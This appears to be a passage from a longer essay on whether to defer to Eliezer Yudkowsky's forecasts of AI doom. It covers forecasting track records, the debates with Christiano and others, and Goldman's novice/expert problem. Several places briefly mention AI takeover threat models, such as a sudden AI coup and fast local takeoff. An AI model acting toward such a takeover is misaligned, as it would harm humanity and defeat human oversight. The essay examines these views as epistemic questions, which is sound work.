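Ngo's other main evidence was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He found this much more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. He also thought it reflected well on Yudkowsky's record that Christiano had a long list of agreements with him, which Ngo expected many other alignment researchers to share.

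Gwern's example was Holden Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In Gwern's telling, Karnofsky came across MIRI's ideas in 2007 and saw no real problem. He assumed that the experts had strong arguments against them, then moved to San Francisco and discovered that the experts had barely thought about the ideas. He later oversaw millions of dollars in grants to MIRI and similar groups. A commenter who disliked Yudkowsky's influence instead thought that a more persuasive advocate would have convinced Karnofsky four years sooner.

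Garfinkel accepted that Karnofsky's story supported Gwern, but he didn't think it meant people should now defer more to Yudkowsky's risk estimates than to Karnofsky's. He gave the example of someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their estimates, though they stay much closer to 0% than to 50%. They have moved toward the person who gave the early warning, but that person's estimate may still have been the least accurate.

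If an early warning put the risk at 50% and the typical estimate later rose from 1% to 5%, the old consensus was 4 points away from the new one and the warning was 45 points away. AI risk looks similar. Someone who ignored the risk in 2010 and now agrees with Christiano's 20% has moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's 99% but is still much nearer to their old view.

A further difficulty, which one commenter raised, is that Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will kill everyone hasn't come true, even though more people now find it reasonable. If it does come true, nobody will be alive to revise their opinion of him. The field's change of mind is evidence that his arguments were good enough to persuade intelligent people, and that evidence is only as strong as their reasons for being persuaded.

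### Deferring to people who are deferring

Ngo's most interesting objection concerned choosing advisers by how sensible their stated probabilities look. Yudkowsky mostly reports the conclusions of his own reasoning. Suppose a colleague's reasoning also gives a high number, say 60%, but she notices that most of her peers say 10% and publicly reports 20%. Her 20% is an all-things-considered credence. It will often be more accurate than 60%, since pooling many opinions tends to cancel out individual mistakes, and it will nearly always sound more reasonable.

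Newcomers therefore learn to trust her. But much of her estimate came from her peers, who may have adjusted theirs in the same way. If enough people do this, newcomers are deferring to people who are also deferring, and hardly anyone is adding information. Meanwhile, the few who publicly work things out for themselves lose influence, because their unadjusted conclusions look extreme and anyone can find a few bad ones in the archives.

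A reader usually can't tell whether an adviser's estimate reflects only the adviser's own reasoning or also takes other people's views into account. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky may be worse calibrated than other people, or he may report the first kind of estimate while they report the second. When Shah attributed a 99.99% chance of doom to Yudkowsky, Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered figure was less extreme. Another commenter put that figure at around 95% and explained that Yudkowsky quoted numbers like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", which in effect meant assuming that none of his claims was too pessimistic. The commenter thought this was a terrible habit. The habit could explain some of Yudkowsky's apparent overconfidence, but 95% is still far above what Christiano or Garfinkel believed.

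Ngo seems right to me about how a community can go wrong, but his worry also weakens his own best evidence. If people moved toward Yudkowsky over the decade partly because they were deferring to him, their agreement is weaker evidence that he was right. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's colleague Soares, who came to the field much later and is about equally pessimistic, should count as a second opinion. Someone else replied that Soares would hardly have become director of MIRI if he had disagreed. Karnofsky's change of mind is stronger evidence, because he was publicly dismissive at first.

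In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) describes the harm done by deference as someone who deferred himself. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, and when people asked why, he gave them a long explanation of how it would help with alignment. He now wishes he had told them that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew maths. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AGI, yet he thinks that deference to Yudkowsky led a whole group of people to put too much into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build AGI. He suggests that people admit when they are deferring. A listener who hears "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does" can check Yudkowsky's reasons, and won't count the speaker's view as independent support. This takes little effort, and it deals with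 Ngo's problem without anyone having to ignore track records.

### Kokotajlo's test

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, proposed a more concrete way to judge Yudkowsky, which was to ask whom it would have been best to defer to in the past. In a comment under Garfinkel's post, he answered that between about 2004 and 2014, Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to defer to on AGI and its risks. After 2014, he thought, Yudkowsky would still have been in the top ten, and anyone who dropped him from their list would have missed important things. He challenged Garfinkel to name ten people who deserved at least as much deference.

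In later edits, Kokotajlo decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better than Yudkowsky, even over twenty years. He also stressed that Yudkowsky seemed overconfident "not just now but historically", and didn't seem to listen to other people or understand their positions well. He wrote that readers should hear Yudkowsky's criticisms of other views but not defer to them.

The test is good because it compares Yudkowsky with the advisers who were available, most of whom weren't thinking about the problem. Somebody who followed him in 2008 would have started worrying about alignment years before most AI researchers did. Kokotajlo compared him to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb and its danger to humanity several years before anyone else, but who also predicted that the Nazis would win the war.

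But the answer depends on the dates. Counting from 2004 leaves out the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 plan to build transhuman AI, the two clearest failures on Garfinkel's list. In another comment, Kokotajlo claimed that nobody who had been talking about these topics for more than twenty years had a record as good as Yudkowsky's. He thought that Bostrom, Shulman and perhaps Gwern had matched it over the previous ten years, and that arguably about a dozen people had done somewhat better over the previous five. So even by this sympathetic account, Yudkowsky had lost most of his lead by 2022.

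This brings Kokotajlo surprisingly close to Garfinkel, who wanted to treat Yudkowsky as one voice among a dozen or so. If a reader defers equally to ten people, with Yudkowsky at 99% and the other nine averaging 15%, the result is about 23%. With twelve people, it is 22%. Another commenter pointed out that being the best single adviser doesn't make someone better than the average of all the good ones. A newcomer in 2022 could also consult many more serious researchers than a newcomer in 2005.

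The cryptographer Wei Dai made a different objection in the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*. Dai listed decisions by Yudkowsky that he had thought were obvious mistakes at the time. Yudkowsky tried to build the technology first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to do the same. He thought a small team could win that race while also doing the extra work of making its AI safe. He expected faster progress on decision theory than anyone has made. He also wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he didn't push back when they did.

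Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background and that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the strategy as well. Benson-Tilsen replied that writing the background was strong evidence of being good at strategy, and that it made more sense to judge Yudkowsky by comparison with a world without him. A third person wasn't sure that world would be worse, since one of Yudkowsky's main effects may have been to draw talented young people into building AI. By Kokotajlo's test, Yudkowsky does very well at identifying what was worth worrying about but less well at deciding what to do about it.

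### Early because right, or early because overconfident

Garfinkel's main reply to Ngo was that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. He readily agreed that Yudkowsky was innovative. But by 2022 the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously. It still needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%, and thinking of the problem first doesn't show that someone can answer that question.

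He gave two comparisons. The first person to take the lab-leak theory of covid seriously, when others dismissed it, isn't necessarily the most reliable judge today of whether it is true. And if the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were still alive, he wouldn't necessarily be the best person to ask whether it is true.

Garfinkel thought people should tend to defer more to pioneers, if only because they have had longer to think. He also saw reasons to defer to them less. They may be attached to their theory and want it to be as important as possible. They may have been early because they were too confident, and believed the theory before the evidence justified it. And sceptics who changed their minds, like Karnofsky, have shown some open-mindedness that pioneers never had to show.

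Some research supports the idea that overconfident people are often early. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derived this from a formal model and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in professional economic forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they also make more extreme predictions that come true.

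For example, imagine equal numbers of reckless and careful forecasters. The reckless ones pick half of all new products at random and predict they will be huge hits. The careful ones predict hits so rarely that they catch only one real hit in ten. When a hit arrives, half the reckless forecasters and a tenth of the careful ones will have predicted it, so five out of six correct forecasters are reckless.

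Someone who predicts doom from everything looks prescient only if we count the hits and ignore the misses. Yudkowsky has raised two alarms in about 25 years, which hardly fits that description. A commenter under Garfinkel's post made the subtler point that someone with a general bias toward expecting doom will spend more time looking for dangers, and so may well find real ones that others have missed. Such a person could even rank dangers well by importance while giving all of them probabilities that are too high. If so, Yudkowsky's success in spotting AI risk is only weak evidence that he is not biased about its size.

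### Influence, accuracy and the magnetic storm

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders also gave him credit for his influence. Gwern argued that the organisations whose researchers now disagreed with him wouldn't exist without him. Garfinkel's thought experiment about the magnetic storm was an answer to this sort of argument. In it, the storm delivers Yudkowsky's unpublished ideas straight to his readers, so he has the same beliefs and reasons as in real life but plays no part in spreading them. Anyone who would trust his forecasts less in that world is giving him credit for his influence, which has no bearing on whether the forecasts are accurate.

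The best reply was that choosing what to work on and publish expresses a belief that can prove right, and that a Yudkowsky who left his essays in a drawer would get no credit for that choice. The same commenter added that many smart people have considered Yudkowsky's opinions and agreed with him. The commenter thought the storm would remove this evidence too, but that seems wrong, because the readers in the story still receive the ideas and can judge them.

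Garfinkel could accept the first point without changing his position much, since he already wanted to judge Yudkowsky by his beliefs, and "this problem is important and neglected" was a very good belief to hold in 2005. But Yudkowsky's earlier choices count too, and in 2000 he thought the most important thing was to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

Influence is also hard to measure. Shah thought Yudkowsky's influence was probably positive, but he had heard several machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". He also found it plausible that, without Yudkowsky, Bostrom would still have written *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell would still have given his talks on alignment. The storm lets a reader ignore influence and consider only what Yudkowsky believed and why.

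### Directionally right but overconfident

Ngo and Kokotajlo both came to describe Yudkowsky as right about the direction but prone to overstating how far to go. Kokotajlo advised updating toward Yudkowsky's credences without adopting them, and thinking "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

Moving to "probably doomed" is more than a correction for overconfidence, because it still means a probability above 50%. Yudkowsky was directionally right in 2008 compared with people who gave the risk no thought, which is a good reason for someone who puts the risk at 0% to move up. But it gives someone at 20% who has already taken the arguments into account very little reason to move up again. To get from 20% to "probably doomed" on Yudkowsky's authority, a reader would need evidence that he is good at telling a 20% risk from a 60% one, and being early isn't evidence of that.

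Ngo thought the main value of deference in big-picture forecasting was in deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine them all. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), he later recommended deferring to the advice that follows from a person's worldview rather than to the person's credences, although he and Shah disagreed about how the weights should work. A reader with ten hours to spend on AI risk should probably spend several of them reading Yudkowsky, since someone who has found an important neglected idea before is more likely than most people to have found another. The reader can spend an afternoon examining an idea and reject it if it doesn't hold up.

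Adopting someone else's probability is riskier. In *Dangers of deference*, a September 2022 post, Benson-Tilsen pointed out that an adopted opinion comes without the detailed thinking behind it, so the person who adopts it can't update it correctly when new evidence arrives. Someone who adopts Yudkowsky's 99% estimate doesn't know which discoveries about AI should lower it to 90% or 50%, and has to wait for him to change his mind.

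## Whether informal claims make a track record at all

Garfinkel and Ngo drew opposite lessons from Yudkowsky's past, but both assumed that people can judge his forecasting ability from old essays and debates. Jotto999 thought these show very little about it. His post, published a month before Garfinkel's, opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble in the markets while saying that nobody can predict when a recession will come. The pundit reminds everyone of his warning whenever shares fall, and he is never wrong because he never gives a date.

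Jotto999 wanted forecasts to meet four requirements before anyone takes credit for them. The forecaster has to record them in advance. They have to be clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened. They need numerical probabilities, because "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and calculating a Brier score requires a number. And there have to be enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

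He made no exception for experts, who he thought usually forecast only slightly better than other people. He also rejected the excuse that short-run questions can't test long-run judgment. People who are well calibrated on three-year questions about AI may still be hopeless at thirty-year questions, but if anyone has long-run skill, he expected to find it among them rather than among people who are poorly calibrated on the shorter questions.

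### What Yudkowsky had said

Two of Yudkowsky's remarks about Metaculus prompted the post. On 18 April 2022, after the site's users had brought forward their date for a weak form of general AI by about five years, he wrote about having to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". This remark reflects the sound principle that if you already know next year's news will make your forecast earlier, you should make it earlier today. On 12 May, the date moved by about as much again after DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't updated on the news.

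In a comment under the post, Zack Davis suggested that Yudkowsky had made his own large update in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how well deep learning worked. David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, explained why he updated only after Gato. The question required a single system to handle both language and games, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. His update was partly about the terms of the question, which someone who hadn't entered a forecast didn't have to consider.

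The third remark was older. In his 2021 argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed to have fared better than Hanson. He added that he had judged the importance of AGI better than other early effective altruists. He also praised two heads of AI companies for bold predictions: Demis Hassabis for foreseeing that deep learning would work, and Dario Amodei for foreseeing what larger language models would do. He told Christiano that he could start producing "a track record like this" by announcing what he found bold and predictable about the next five years.

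Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" to have a great forecasting track record. Kokotajlo objected that the quotations didn't show this. He had expected a boastful tweet, but what he found seemed much more reasonable. He argued that people can think their AGI forecasts are better than Metaculus's without thinking they have a track record to prove it, which was how he saw his own forecasts. Jotto999 accepted the point, crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied".

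It seems fair to say that Yudkowsky implied he had a good forecasting record. When Bensinger argued that Yudkowsky had merely said one Metaculus estimate was wrong, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had often claimed to predict better than other people and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. For example, Yudkowsky had written that the sort of person convinced by one of Christiano's arguments was the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and then been surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3.

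Kokotajlo also conceded that it was reasonable for outsiders who don't know the literature on AI to defer to Metaculus instead of to him or Yudkowsky. He believed his own forecasts were better, but he couldn't show this to a stranger, because most questions about AGI wouldn't resolve for years.

Yudkowsky also replied. In April he had asked whether a forecast of what the Metaculus forecast would be in three years might be saner than the current one. He now said he had implicitly predicted another update within three years, and he claimed this as a successful advance prediction because an update came within a month. Eli Tyre, another commenter, answered that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten about it.

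The user artifex also pointed out that the prediction was very easy, because the Metaculus date jumped around so much that most of the site's users would have expected it to move five years earlier at some point within three years. Artifex later reported that the date was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time after that. Since the forecast moved seven years later in two months, its direction was not excruciatingly predictable.

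Yudkowsky declined to give a date for AGI because he thought naming particular years harmed his thinking, and he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He also worried that giving a date might harm other people's mental health. He acknowledged, though, that he acted like someone whose median date for AGI was well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research found, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them. Jotto999 also noted that Yudkowsky had already been telling people for years that they were doomed, despite his concern for their mental health.

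### "Less surprised" in hindsight

Yudkowsky's claim about Hanson relies on comparing how well two old views fit later events. Davis thought this could be worth doing and gave an example in Yudkowsky's favor, but he didn't think it produced a forecasting record. If neither person predicted an event, someone has to explain afterward why it should have been less surprising under one view than the other. Davis thought such an explanation was about as easy to rationalize as the view itself.

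An exchange between Christiano and Habryka in the same comments shows the problem. Christiano argued that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, which made it look even less likely than in 2008 that a handful of people could build an AI and take over the world. Habryka answered that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and he guessed that teams of ten would keep advancing the field. Christiano replied that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world. Each man could reconcile the other's facts with his own view, and Christiano eventually called the discussion unproductive. He thought it mostly confirmed that later events can settle a disagreement only if people make predictions in advance. Habryka agreed to look for better-defined questions.

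Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence", although he had also expected very large teams to keep contributing. He said he had moved away from the small-team hypothesis over the past year, but still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the frontier. His informal guess had some value, because there was evidence to compare it with and he changed his mind. But he had never said how often he expected small teams to lead, so nobody could tell whether he had changed his mind enough.

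### Linus Pauling and the uneven standard

The best reply to Jotto999 came from Bensinger, after Garfinkel's post appeared. He thought the narrow definition gave "track record" a strange meaning. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later made bad arguments for taking huge doses of vitamin C. Someone deciding whether to trust Pauling on a new question would want to know about both, but the narrow definition excludes them from his track record because neither consisted of probabilities about future events.

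Bensinger complained mainly about inconsistency. Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky used "track record" for his own informal successes and those of Hassabis and Amodei, but shared Garfinkel's post on Twitter when it listed Yudkowsky's informal failures. Bensinger suspected that people would keep applying the strict standard to claims they disliked and forget it when equally informal evidence supported their own side.

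Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's list wasn't a forecasting record either. But if someone without scored forecasts suggests that he has been anticipating events well, it is fair to point to his informal statements that look wrong. Otherwise nobody could criticize any pundit. Jotto999 also denied seeing the informal evidence as worthless. He thought bets, for example, were less informative than a long series of scored forecasts but better than nothing.

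This is a reasonable defense of sharing the list, because a critic can test a boast using the boaster's own kind of evidence. It is a weaker defense of the definition, because once Jotto999 allows informal errors to count against Yudkowsky's reputation, informal successes must be able to count for it, and the rule would then be that both count a little.

A rule that counts only scored forecasts also leaves almost nobody to compare Yudkowsky with. In a later review of the post, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on one man, since few people in the community had a significant forecasting record. Under such a rule, a newcomer has as little record to go on for most of Yudkowsky's critics as for Yudkowsky.

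Bensinger endorsed a more moderate position by Elizabeth van Nostrand, another member of the community. She thought that narrow forecasts were much harder to fake than other predictions, and that people who make vague predictions shouldn't get credit for whatever happens. But she also thought that narrow forecasting works for only a small fraction of problems, often not the most important ones. For example, an investor may correctly believe that a stock is overpriced but hardly be able to make money from that belief without knowing when the price will fall.

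Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined someone in 1970 predicting that computers would progress more than rockets. The prediction was clearly right, but it is hard to write a test for it that couldn't fail on a technicality. Jotto999 suggested asking several questions at once, so that one badly worded question would matter little. The forecaster could predict each industry's share of the economy, how many people would own a computer or fly in a rocket, and how fast the costs of computing and of launching cargo would fall. Jotto999 admitted that this is laborious, but it shows that a broad claim can be made specific enough to test.

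The four requirements also don't stand or fall together. Some of Yudkowsky's claims meet more of them than others:

| Claim | Made in advance? | Clear outcome? | Probability given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | Yes | Yes | No |
| His team's AI reaches "transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median date for AGI well before 2050 | Yes | Depends on the definition of AGI | Roughly, above 50% |
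| Metaculus's date will move again | Only by implication | No | No |
| He came off better than Hanson in 2008 | No | No | No |
| Olympiad bet with Christiano | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth requirement applies to the whole collection, which is far too small to meet it. But Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast failed whether or not he attached a number to it. It is better evidence than his verdict on his own debate, even though both are informal. People can reasonably give a claim more weight the more clearly it could have failed, and less if someone picked it out afterwards to make a point.

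Bensinger and Jotto999 would still disagree about how much the scored forecasts add. Bensinger guessed that a hundred old predictions about AI benchmarks from each influential thinker would make up 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason about AGI. He thought Jotto999 would say closer to 90% or 100%. But Bensinger and Yudkowsky both doubted that anyone could predict the details of AI progress extremely well for years, so Bensinger would change his mind if somebody did.

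### The Moon and the date

That doubt is central to Bensinger's explanation of why Yudkowsky made so few scorable forecasts. He argued that an eventual outcome can be much easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone who understands physics could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing the decade, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Likewise, Yudkowsky claimed to know roughly where AI was heading, but not what would happen each year. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would have made short-run predictions in 2010 and 2015 if he had believed he could.

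Yudkowsky described the disagreement similarly. In his story, business continues as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth stays smooth even as it ends the world. Both would therefore predict that current trends continue for the next few years, so the early data wouldn't favor either of them.

Christiano accepted that this was possible, but replied that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky couldn't later say that the world had gone the way he said. Yudkowsky had been treating AlphaGo and similar surprises as evidence that progress is jumpy and that people like Christiano keep getting caught out. If past surprises were evidence for his view, he ought to expect more of them, which would mean the two men did disagree about the near future.

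This seems right, and it leaves Yudkowsky with a choice. He can say that his view makes no unusual predictions until AI becomes very powerful, in which case the years since 2008 haven't confirmed it. Or he can say that recent history supports it, in which case he should be able to predict some things about the next few years better than his critics. Bensinger's Moon example defends the first position well but doesn't help with the second.

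The example also depends on how well tested the theory was. A physicist in 1900 could trust the prediction about the Moon because Newton's laws had already passed many tests on planets, tides and cannonballs. No theory of how superintelligent AI would behave has a comparable history of successful tests. Supporters of such a theory have to rely on the arguments for it, or on its predictions about weaker systems.

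Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky's view should at least make smooth trends less likely. If a gradualist expects a particular trend to continue, someone who believes in sudden jumps should give that a somewhat lower probability. Christiano listed areas where he expected to do better than Yudkowsky, including scores on AI benchmarks, revenue from AI products and the amount companies would invest.

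Yudkowsky and Christiano once came close to a disagreement that could later be scored. Yudkowsky had the impression that romantic chatbots would be earning a billion dollars a year before self-driving cars could drive freely on the roads. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if the chatbots passed a billion dollars in revenue before self-driving cars passed ten billion. Neither gave a probability, and Yudkowsky worried that existing self-driving technology might find a lightly regulated niche worth ten billion, and that chatbots in China might already have passed a billion. He said they were still only drawing images of the future, though he thought even that was a lot of progress.

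According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky repeatedly offered a different test. Christiano would list many concrete predictions of smooth progress, and Yudkowsky would bet against the whole set without saying which would fail. A critic replied that this put only Christiano's reputation at risk, since Yudkowsky would judge the results against some baseline in his head.

Both men could easily meet the critic's objection by saying how many of the predictions they expect to come true. Suppose there are 20 unrelated trends, and Christiano gives each a 90% chance of continuing while Yudkowsky gives each 75%. If 18 continue, that result was about four times as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's. If only 15 continue, it was about six times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Yudkowsky could take this test without predicting a particular breakthrough or a date for AGI. Real trends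 in AI aren't independent, so the evidence would be weaker than in this example.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Long before the argument about Yudkowsky, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can decide between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts (such as credentials), signs of interests or biases, and track records.

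The first four are difficult to use. Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. They can sometimes see that one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does, which is a modest reason to trust the first. But Goldman warned that speed and polish may show only that someone is a skilled debater. Credentials help less in a young field, which has few established authorities to award them. Looking for bias can work well. Goldman cited a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. It helps less in AI risk, where employees of AI companies have reasons to think the risk is manageable and people whose organizations exist to warn about it have reasons to think it is large.

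Counting the experts on each side works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with probabilities. Let *X* mean that one expert believes a claim *H*, and *Y* that a second expert believes it too. The two beliefs together favor *H* by this ratio:

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

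Suppose one expert believes 80% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones. Her belief in a claim then favors it by 4 to 1. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view independently, the ratio becomes 16 to 1. But if the second believes whatever she believes, he is equally likely to agree with her whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. It also stays there if he copies her only 40% of the time, provided he is no more likely to copy her when she is right.

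Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence, but how can a novice who can't judge claims in the field tell whether an expert's past claims were true? He answered that a claim can be out of a novice's reach at one time and easy to check at another. His example was the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see for themselves. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about such things, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they don't.

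### Which claims about AI turn into eclipses

The eclipse is almost an ideal case. The astronomer names a day and a place, everyone can see the result, and the same method produces many predictions. Claims about AI risk vary widely in how far they share these features.

Claims about what AI will be able to do by a given date come closest to making a track record. Anyone can check whether an AI has won a medal or passed an agreed test. "AGI by 2050" is harder to check, because people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Christiano said in 2022 that he could easily imagine someone arguing that it already had. He preferred to forecast a more dramatic event, such as humanity capturing more than 1% of the sun's energy or, more seriously, energy capture doubling within a year. Nobody would argue about whether such an event had happened, but a novice might have to wait a long time to judge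 the forecast.

Claims about the order of events are useful because some of them can be checked before any catastrophe. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expected AI to help significantly with research, including alignment research, well before it was catastrophically dangerous. He understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to other fields. If AI makes such contributions for years without improving itself extremely fast, which a novice could observe, that should count against the view Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky.

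People can change when their predictions start to apply. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often takes something that will matter in the long run and asserts, without argument, that it will matter early. If it hasn't appeared yet, Yudkowsky can say that AI isn't advanced enough. Christiano thought this helped make Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess" and led Yudkowsky to overrate it in hindsight.

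A prediction of extinction can never be confirmed the way a predicted eclipse can, because nobody would survive to check it. If the world outlasts a date that pessimists have named, people will say the pessimists were wrong. One commenter under Jotto999's post called this a lose-lose situation for anyone worried about safety, and thought it explained why Yudkowsky avoided giving dates. Another replied that Yudkowsky was already famous for predicting doom, so being vague about the date hardly protected him. This commenter added that someone known for intellectual openness should make it easy for people to find his errors.

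Betting doesn't solve this. Yudkowsky has an even-odds bet of $100, adjusted for inflation, with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world will end by 1 January 2030. A commenter who had studied such bets concluded that neither side's confidence can be inferred from the odds, because the winner would have no use for the money if the world ended. Jotto999 had praised Yudkowsky for making the bet but agreed that it gives very little information.

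A novice therefore can't check the claim they care most about and has to judge people by related claims they can check. A novice judging Goldman's astronomer doesn't have this problem, because past eclipses are the same sort of event as the next one.

### Going through the claims one at a time

Christiano's post also suggests a way to avoid scoring people. He assessed Yudkowsky's position claim by claim instead of deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky in general. For example, he agreed that AI might seize power in a sudden coup that leaves people little chance to resist. He also agreed that society could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures wouldn't force anyone to solve it in time. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to conclude that researchers can't learn much about alignment from experiments before the first critical attempt.

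Some of the disagreements are about analogies. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to natural selection, which produced humans who don't care about spreading their genes as widely as possible. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expected that breeding humans for friendliness would have produced friendly humans, at least within the current range of human abilities. Readers can consider whether this is a good analogy without knowing either man's record.

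Christiano's list lets readers accept a pessimist's warning about one step of the argument and reject a warning about another, which a single deference weight doesn't allow. It also gave other researchers specific claims to respond to. One commenter said he would have agreed with almost all of the claims even if he hadn't known who made them, and then listed the exceptions. Another had privately written down his disagreements with *AGI Ruin* before Christiano posted, and found that the two lists overlapped a lot. By Goldman's reasoning, a list written before Christiano's was posted is much stronger evidence than an approving comment written afterwards.

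Yudkowsky asked why that list had been private. Several people answered that his scorn for other people's ideas discouraged them from posting. If they were right, a newcomer who counted public objections would have underestimated how many researchers disagreed with him.

But Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so a reader who can't assess them has two lists of assertions instead of one. When experts disagree, a person can try to settle the issue directly or try to judge which expert is more reliable. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls the direct approach extremely unpromising, because training gives the experts such an advantage. Assessing each claim is therefore probably best for people who already know some of the subject. Others can do this for the few claims they understand, but will have to rely on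 someone else for the rest.

Near the end of his post, Christiano wrote that he thought much of Yudkowsky's case rested on intuitions that Yudkowsky felt experience had confirmed. Christiano's offer to compete at forecasting was a way to test this. Alternatively, the intuitions might come from long practice with arguments, as a mathematician's sense of whether a theorem is true can come from years of writing proofs. That would be respectable, but when two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, neither can settle it by citing experience, and they have to go back to the proof. If Yudkowsky's intuitions came from arguments in this way, Christiano wanted him to set out those arguments in detail and answer the serious objections.

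### When an expert can't explain

Ngo took up the same problem in the comments on Christiano's post. Yudkowsky had told him many times in their debate that his ideas about intelligence and goals were hard to explain. Ngo thought that someone who understood the ideas well enough to justify Yudkowsky's confidence would have found them easier to explain. Another commenter objected that experts can have correct intuitions they can't put into words. Outsiders may reasonably ask for an explanation before they believe an expert, but the expert's own confidence should depend on whether the intuitions are right.

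Ngo agreed that this can happen and called it a judgment call. Three considerations affect how far he trusts an expert in this position. The expert should find it much easier to explain their ideas to other experts than to the public, and much easier to explain the ideas to other experts than to persuade them. He also thinks the expert's intuitions are much more likely to be correct if the expert has a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen those intuitions.

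Ngo didn't think Yudkowsky did particularly well on any of these. The third was why he had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions about the future instead of explanations of the past. Yudkowsky seemed confused that Ngo cared about this, and Ngo came away thinking that Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed. Ngo allowed that Yudkowsky might have detailed ideas about how intelligence works that he was unwilling to publish. If so, Ngo thought Yudkowsky should say that they exist, so that other people could take them into account.

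These tests are useful because they don't require decades of scored forecasts, and a newcomer can apply at least some of them by reading a debate. They are less useful for judging an expert who explains a wrong theory clearly. Ngo still credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress. But he expected any solution to alignment to depend on the particular way AI develops, and thought Yudkowsky's intuitions were too abstract to capture this.

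## Which claims count: the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and other old statements

When Yudkowsky told Christiano that events had favored his own way of thinking, he first cited his 2008 debate with Hanson. The debate is a good test of whether anyone can score old informal claims fairly, because the two men argued about the same questions at great length and in writing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their blog posts, along with a transcript of a live rematch in 2011 and some later essays. Several people have since tried to judge who won. They agree on most of the facts but not on the winner, mainly because they count different claims.

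### What each man predicted

Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local takeoff in which one AI would far surpass the rest of the world within weeks or hours and soon produce technologies that would take humans decades to develop.

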